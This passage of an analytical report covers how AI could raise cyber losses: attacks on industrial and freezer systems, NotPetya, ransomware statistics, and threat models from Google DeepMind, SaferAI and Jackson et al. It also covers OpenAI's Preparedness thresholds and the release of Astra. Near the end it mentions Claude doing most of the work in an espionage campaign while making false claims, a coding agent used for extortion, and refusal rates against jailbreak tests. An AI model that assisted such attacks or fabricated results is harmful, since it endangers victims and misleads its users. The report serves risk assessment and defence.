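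Many plants also have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. To cause an explosion, an attacker has to make the process dangerous and stop the safety system from reacting. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A mistake in their program apparently made the plant shut down safely, and the shutdown exposed them. Some protections, such as mechanical pressure-relief valves, contain no software, so an AI can't hack them.

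AI could shorten the months of study by reading manuals and stolen engineering drawings, but attackers would still find it hard to practise. They can't make an exact copy of a refinery and attack it repeatedly, as they can with a smart contract. Mythos Preview sometimes beat Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, but a real plant may allow only one attempt, and a failed one warns the operators. Defenders, however, have permission to study the real equipment. In January 2026 Anthropic described work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do.

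Simple equipment offers much less protection. In October 2026, attackers changed the temperature settings of refrigeration systems at French supermarkets, and prosecutors counted around 700 victims. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that a similar attack three weeks later spoiled food in several more countries. *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (CNA, 2026) puts the number of countries at eight or more. After the French attack, two manufacturers said that the affected controllers were mainly discontinued products that no longer got security updates. Belgium's cybersecurity agency did not know whether the attackers had used AI.

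A freezer does only one thing, and thousands of shops use the same few controllers, so an attacker needs to know very little about the particular shop. If AI increases physical damage, it will probably do so first through equipment like this, which is cheap, identical across sites, connected to the internet and not protected by an independent cut-off.

### Why average losses mislead

Coveware reported an average ransom payment of $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, but a median of $150,000. A few very large payments can produce such a gap. For example, if 90 of 100 victims paid $150,000 each, the other ten would have to pay about $17.5 million each to bring the average to $1.88 million. In the next quarter the average fell by 45% while the median rose by 167%, so whether ransoms grew depends on which measure is used.

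The gap is wider for losses as a whole. The Binance theft alone was nearly eight times as large as all the ransom payments of 2025. In June 2017 Russian military hackers spread NotPetya, a destructive program, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices and made data unrecoverable around the world. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. An estimate of annual losses based on a few years without such an event would have been far too low.

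NotPetya did so much damage because its victims depended on the same software. Suppose 1,000 dental practices use different booking programs, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its system in an attack. Now suppose they all use one program instead, and an attack has a 1% chance per year of disabling it everywhere. In both cases, an average of ten practices lose their systems each year. Suppose local technicians can restore 20 practices a week.

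| | Different programs | The same program |
|---|---|---|
| Practices hit in a typical year | about 10 | none |
| Practices hit in a one-in-a-hundred year | about 18 | 1,000 |
| Time until the last one reopens | one week | 50 weeks |
| Average downtime per century, in practice-weeks | 1,000 | 25,500 |

The average number of victims is the same, but the shared program causes 25 times as much downtime because the technicians can't keep up. Patients are also worse off than the table suggests. If ten practices close, the other 990 can see the urgent cases from those ten, but if all 1,000 close, those patients have nowhere else to go.

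### When could AI make extreme events likelier?

An attacker has to reach something that many organisations depend on. AI makes this easier by finding flaws in widely used software, and possibly by breaking into the suppliers that send out updates. The PHP emergency showed that such an opening isn't enough.

The attack also has to work on most of the different systems it meets before anyone can stop it. NotPetya did this without a zero-day in Windows. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and it also spread using passwords taken from machines it had already infected. AI agents could adapt to differences between networks that would stop a fixed program, but they would have to do so quickly. An agent that takes 15 hours to cross one company's network gives other companies time to disconnect. An attacker could avoid this by quietly breaking into many companies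 before striking them all at once, but each additional victim might notice the intrusion.

For serious harm to occur, an attacker must also either want it or fail to foresee it. Most criminals have little reason to wreck thousands of organisations that can't all pay, and a disaster attracts police. NotPetya came from a state, not a criminal gang. If AI lets small groups do what once took a military unit, people with less to lose will be able to try it. Criminals seeking money can also cause a national crisis without planning one. In February 2024 a gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, and pharmacies and clinics across the country couldn't bill for their work. The gang received $22 million, while the attack cost the parent company more than $2 billion.

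Finally, the victims' means of recovery must fail at the same time as their systems. AI could contribute by finding and destroying each network's backups, as human intruders already do.

### Backups, spare capacity and recovery

According to Sophos, victims used backups to recover in 66% of the attacks that encrypted data, up 12 percentage points in a year. Coveware attributes part of the long fall in ransom payments to better backups and recovery planning. It also finds that ransoms are higher when critical systems are lost and backups don't work.

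Backups reduce ransoms more than they reduce harm, because victims still face recovery costs and backups can't undo the theft of data. The average cost of recovery rose by 11% to $1.7 million, according to Sophos. If each of the 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 had that cost, the total would be $4.8 billion, almost six times the ransom payments for all of 2025. The true figure is probably lower if many of the victims are smaller than the organisations Sophos surveyed.

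A backup protects against a capable AI only if the intruder can't reach it from the network. The NotPetya malware destroyed the servers that managed user accounts worldwide for the shipping company Maersk. Maersk could rebuild them only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one from the network. It then reinstalled thousands of servers and tens of thousands of computers in about ten days, while its staff booked cargo by hand.

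Companies that can work by hand, as Maersk and the Ukrainian electricity companies did, lose less while their systems are down. Others can keep spare equipment or arrange for a competitor to take urgent customers. These backups cost money even in years without an attack, so companies tend to cut them, and a competitor may be unable to help if the same attack has hit it too.

AI may speed up recovery by working out what an intruder changed and rebuilding software, but people still have to do some of the work by hand. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but the disruption lasted for days because people had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The hacked refrigeration units in Belgium needed physical modifications as well as new software, and the installation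 company Sabcobel had to start sending out technicians at one in the morning.

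## How do threat models combine these steps into an estimate of risk?

Published threat models mostly combine the steps of an attack in one of two ways. Some add up what each step costs, to find where AI could save attackers the most. Others multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage, to estimate yearly losses. Most of the inputs are experts' guesses, so the results are more useful for showing where experts disagree than for predicting losses.

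### Adding up the costs

Rodriguez and colleagues propose using a fixed set of typical attacks to measure how much cheaper AI makes each phase, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year. They chose seven kinds of attack from their catalogue of AI use in cyber incidents: phishing, malware, floods of traffic that knock services offline, interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two common ways of attacking websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting).

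Ten of Google's attack specialists studied 13 historical cases, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, to find out which phases cost most. They estimated the working days and money that a typical Google expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. The last column below uses the first section's formula for eliminating a step, with costs in place of days.

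| Kill chain phase | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost | Attacks for the same money if the phase were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | 1.56 times |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | 1.24 times |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | 1.21 times |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | 1.11 times |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | 1.09 times |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | 1.07 times |
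| Installation | 2 | 3% | 1.03 times |

If weaponization were free, a well-funded attacker could launch only about 50% more attacks. The change could matter more to people who can't afford to attack at all, since weaponization cost an average of about $207,000.

These averages depend heavily on which attacks are included. Leaving out SolarWinds cuts the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts also estimated the cost of each attack as a one-off, so a gang that reuses its exploits spends much less than 36% of its budget on weaponization.

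The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and more productive, without enabling breakthroughs. Newer models have long since surpassed that result, but even a higher solve rate doesn't show how much time and money AI saves an attacker in each phase. Somebody has to measure those savings to update the basket.

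### Multiplying the chances

The second kind of model estimates the expected loss per year:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs each make ten attempts a year. An attempt has to get through three steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. That gives ten successful attacks a year. If each does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

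Suppose AI raises the chance at the middle step from 0.25 to 0.75. The overall chance triples to 0.15, and the expected loss rises to $30 million. If AI also lets each gang make 20 attempts instead of 10, the expected loss doubles to $60 million.

In this kind of model, AI could make the most difference at the step with the lowest chance of success. Making the middle step certain would multiply the original loss by four, compared with two for the first step and 2.5 for the last. The number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage have no such upper limit, which also makes them harder to estimate.

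Dividing the increase between the two changes is harder, because each one's share depends on which is counted first. If the middle step improves first, it adds $20 million and the extra attempts then add $30 million. In the opposite order, the attempts add $10 million and the better step adds $40 million. Comparing logarithms gives the same split in either order. The better step tripled the loss, which grew sixfold overall, so its share of the increase is log 3 / log 6, or 61%. The extra attempts account for the other 39%.

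### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to nine kinds of attack. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, rated attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states, on their top-priority operations). The last column shows the estimated effect of the best AI of October 2025, compared with a world where AI gives attackers no real help.

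| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and email fraud | Largest increase |
| Level 2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| Level 2 | Organisations with money or data | Stealing passwords to sell access | Increase |
| Level 3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic | Increase |
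| Level 3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Increase |
| Level 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Decrease |
| Level 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| Level 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| Level 5 | Government and defence | Espionage | Decrease |

For each scenario, the team first estimated losses without AI, mostly from data collected before attackers used AI widely. It then broke the attack into ATT&CK tactics, kept those whose failure would make the whole attack fail, and assigned each a probability of success, given that the attacker had succeeded at the previous one.

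The team then used two benchmarks to link these probabilities to what AI can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how likely a step would be to succeed if attackers had an AI that could do a given task but nothing harder. With those answers, anyone can turn a new model's benchmark score into an estimate of losses without asking the experts again.

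The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which is meant to pool a group's knowledge without forcing its members to agree.

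A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates as five invented experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In the $10 million example, suppose that each of the six inputs has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and that their errors are independent. The total then has a 90% range of roughly $2 million to $55 million. Multiplying the upper limits of all six inputs would give $640 million, which is far too pessimistic because all six are unlikely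 to be that high at once.

### What the SaferAI results can support

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could do every benchmark task. None of the formula's four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts cited the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure as reasons.

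According to the summary, the three tactics AI helped most with were Execution (running the attacker's code), Impact and Initial Access. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. But the pattern varied, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of initial access fell.

Murray and colleagues say the results aren't a forecast and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. But the results may be less useful for this than the team believes, because some of the comparisons depend on how the simulated experts behaved.

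The two decreases show the problem. They came partly from the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly from a statistical side effect. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated averages with the formula

mean = (low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

Suppose the best guess for the damage without AI is $1 million, with a range of $0.2 million to $10 million and a mean of about $2.4 million. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.5 million but narrows the range to $1–2 million, which lowers the mean to $1.5 million. The model then records a decrease in damage, even though the expert's best guess was higher with AI. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

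In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If an expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, the total is 37 times lower, because the three are multiplied together. The human experts predicted much larger increases in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human experts weren't fully reliable either, as one gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline.

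The phishing estimate showed the largest effect of current AI, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The estimate therefore relies on guesses about how skill at hacking puzzles carries over to writing fraudulent emails.

### Where multiplication goes wrong

The formula in the $10 million example assumes that the three steps are independent. If the same badly defended organisations are weak at every step, an attacker who succeeds against one at the hardest step will also succeed at the other two. The overall chance is then 0.25, the lowest of the three, and the expected loss is $50 million. With the same individual chances, the expected loss is zero if no organisation is weak at all three steps.

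Correlation also changes the effect of AI. When the weaknesses coincide, raising the middle step's probability to 0.75 makes the last step, at 0.4, the least likely to succeed. The loss rises from $50 million to $80 million, a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of three when the steps are independent. A modeller who ignores correlation could underestimate today's losses and overestimate the proportional increase from AI. Murray and colleagues asked for each step's chance given success at the previous one, which is the right remedy if experts can answer accurately.

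Attackers can also switch between routes. Suppose the gangs double their attempts in the exploit scenario by giving up 200 phishing attempts, each with a 4% chance of causing $1 million of damage. Losses from exploits rise from $30 million to $60 million, but phishing losses fall by $8 million, so the net increase is $22 million. Murray and colleagues considered modelling several routes at once, as an attack graph does. They decided against it because no single network represents all the others, data on particular networks are scarce, and the experts would have had too many numbers to estimate. They acknowledge that their nine scenarios don't add up to a total for all cybercrime.

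Defenders react too. If organisations respond to the improved middle step by cutting attackers' chance of success at the first step from 0.5 to 0.2, the overall chance falls from 0.15 to 0.06. With the original number of attempts, the loss is then $12 million, close to its starting level. The SaferAI models leave out such reactions because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. Their estimates are therefore most relevant to the period before defenders catch up.

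Extreme losses cause a different kind of error. The average damage of $1 million could arise if nearly all attacks cost $500,000 but one in 1,000 costs about $500 million. With ten successful attacks a year, a typical year's loss is $5 million, and a $500 million attack happens about once a century. A modeller with ten years of records has a 90% chance of having no such attack in them, and would then estimate the average damage at half its true value. Murray and colleagues agree that asking experts about averages handles such cases badly, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

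The choice of data can matter as much as any of this. When a model multiplies its factors, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. Google puts the share of published flaws that attackers exploit at 0.23%, while Cyentia puts it at 6%, so a modeller's choice between the two can change the risk estimate 26-fold.

### From an estimate to a threshold

AI developers need to decide when a model is too risky to release without extra protection. Most have published thresholds for this, but few use probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the companies' cyber thresholds generally treated risk as yes-or-no and relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many compared a new model with existing AI, so each small increase in risk could look acceptable while the total kept growing.

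A few thresholds did include numbers. The AI company Magic set one at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft would have counted a doubling of an operator's productivity as high risk, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

They propose using Bayesian networks like those in the attack graphs described earlier, but with nodes for anything that affects the risk, such as a model's test scores, its users' skill and the damage per attack. Entering new test results would then update the estimated loss.

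Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $30 million, and an 80% chance that it would change nothing. The overall expected loss is then $14 million. The developer then runs a test that a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time.

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected loss |
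|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | $14 million |
| Pass | 43% | $18.6 million |
| Fail | 3% | $10.7 million |

If the developer had decided in advance to add safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeded 25%, a pass on the test would trigger them. But a model that passes is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous, which a yes-or-no threshold based on the same test would not show.

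Modellers can also combine expert opinion with data in the network. One method treats the opinion as a set of imaginary observations. If an expert puts the success rate at 5% and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of 100 attempts, it counts as five successes in 100. If 15 of 100 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 20 in 200, or 10%.

Jackson and colleagues present this as a research direction, not a finished threshold. A Bayesian network makes it easier to see which assumption drives a result and to correct that assumption later. It can't determine how much risk is tolerable, and they note that no widely accepted rule exists for deciding this.

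### OpenAI's High and Critical categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold works in practice. It has two levels for cybersecurity.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Build zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
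| Main risk | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, or attacks too new to predict |
| Required response | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

The definition of High describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and lists the two abilities in the table as ways of doing so. This assumes that attackers are held back by a lack of those abilities. In early 2026, a surge in new flaws added almost nothing to first-month exploitation, which suggests that something else was limiting many attackers. If a ransomware gang's victims refuse to pay, for example, automating its break-ins with AI would not solve that problem. A model can therefore have one of the listed abilities without removing the bottleneck that limits a particular group.

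The categories have nevertheless affected decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% with a newer model in November. The company began planning as though every new model could reach the High category, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

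OpenAI concluded in August that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to training and testing. This is the kind of decision under uncertainty that Jackson and colleagues want, although OpenAI didn't publish a probability.

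OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against harmful use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had started rewriting the framework by mid-August, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

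### Does crossing a threshold imply a given level of harm?

A capability threshold doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. In the loss formula, a more capable model raises the chance of success and perhaps the number of attempts, but the loss also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well victims recover. OpenAI relied on this distinction when it released Astra, judging that the model's capabilities were Critical but that safeguards had made the risk of severe harm low enough for release.

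It is hard to estimate how much safeguards reduce harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within eight tries. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers to monitor for abuse across conversations. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access. They suggest that future threat models multiply the resulting risk estimate by the probability of getting such access.

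The ratings also cover wide ranges of ability. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical in its system card for the GPT-6 models.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (older flaws) | 81.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's test on flaws disclosed in summer 2026 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |

The two models look similar on the first test but differ greatly on the others. OpenAI based its decision about Sol on all the evidence together, which is sensible but means outsiders can't calculate the exact threshold.

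OpenAI also sets its threshold for severe harm far above ordinary losses, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, which is far below that threshold. AI could therefore cause a large and lasting increase in cybercrime without causing the severe harm that the framework is designed to prevent.

Models below a threshold can also cause serious harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in 2025, with demands of up to $500,000. OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High for cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies concentrate on spectacular new abilities and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks.

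A threshold is therefore more useful as a signal to investigate and add safeguards than as an estimate of harm. Linking a threshold to harm requires a threat model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process for developing risk scenarios and threat models, but a scenario becomes an estimate only when someone assigns numbers to it.

### How do the estimates compare with what happened?

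The espionage estimate looks the weakest in hindsight. SaferAI's simulated experts expected the AI of late 2025 to hinder top-level spies slightly. A month before the paper came out, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. The spies evidently found AI worth using, although Claude's false claims wasted some of their time and the group may have ranked below level 5.

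Whether ransomware did more harm in 2025 depends on how harm is measured. Total ransom payments fell, even though the number of victims rose by half. But if the 11% rise in average recovery costs that Sophos found applied to all victims, total recovery costs grew by about two-thirds. The SaferAI models estimate economic damage, which recovery costs reflect more closely than ransom payments do. These figures don't show how much of the change was due to AI.

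The Google DeepMind researchers were right to single out weaponization as a phase of an attack whose cost AI might cut. By mid-2026, AI could build some exploits cheaply, and attackers were using more high-risk flaws. This supports their choice of phase, but not any particular estimate of how many more attacks would follow. Their judgement that AI offered attackers mostly speed and scale held for only about a year.

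Loss estimates are hard to test properly, even with good records. In the example with ten expected successes a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 8% of years. A single year with 15 is therefore weak evidence that AI has raised the rate by half, but 30 would be hard to explain by chance. Estimates that assume unrestricted access are even harder to test, because low losses might only mean that safeguards worked.

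Modellers could learn faster by testing each factor separately. They could publish dated predictions of the number of active gangs, attempts per gang or the success rate of a particular step, then compare them with later records. For the steps inside a network, they could compare predictions with what human and AI attackers achieve on test networks. The Swedish experiment on attack graphs did this with human attackers, and it exposed errors that would not have shown up in a total for annual losses.
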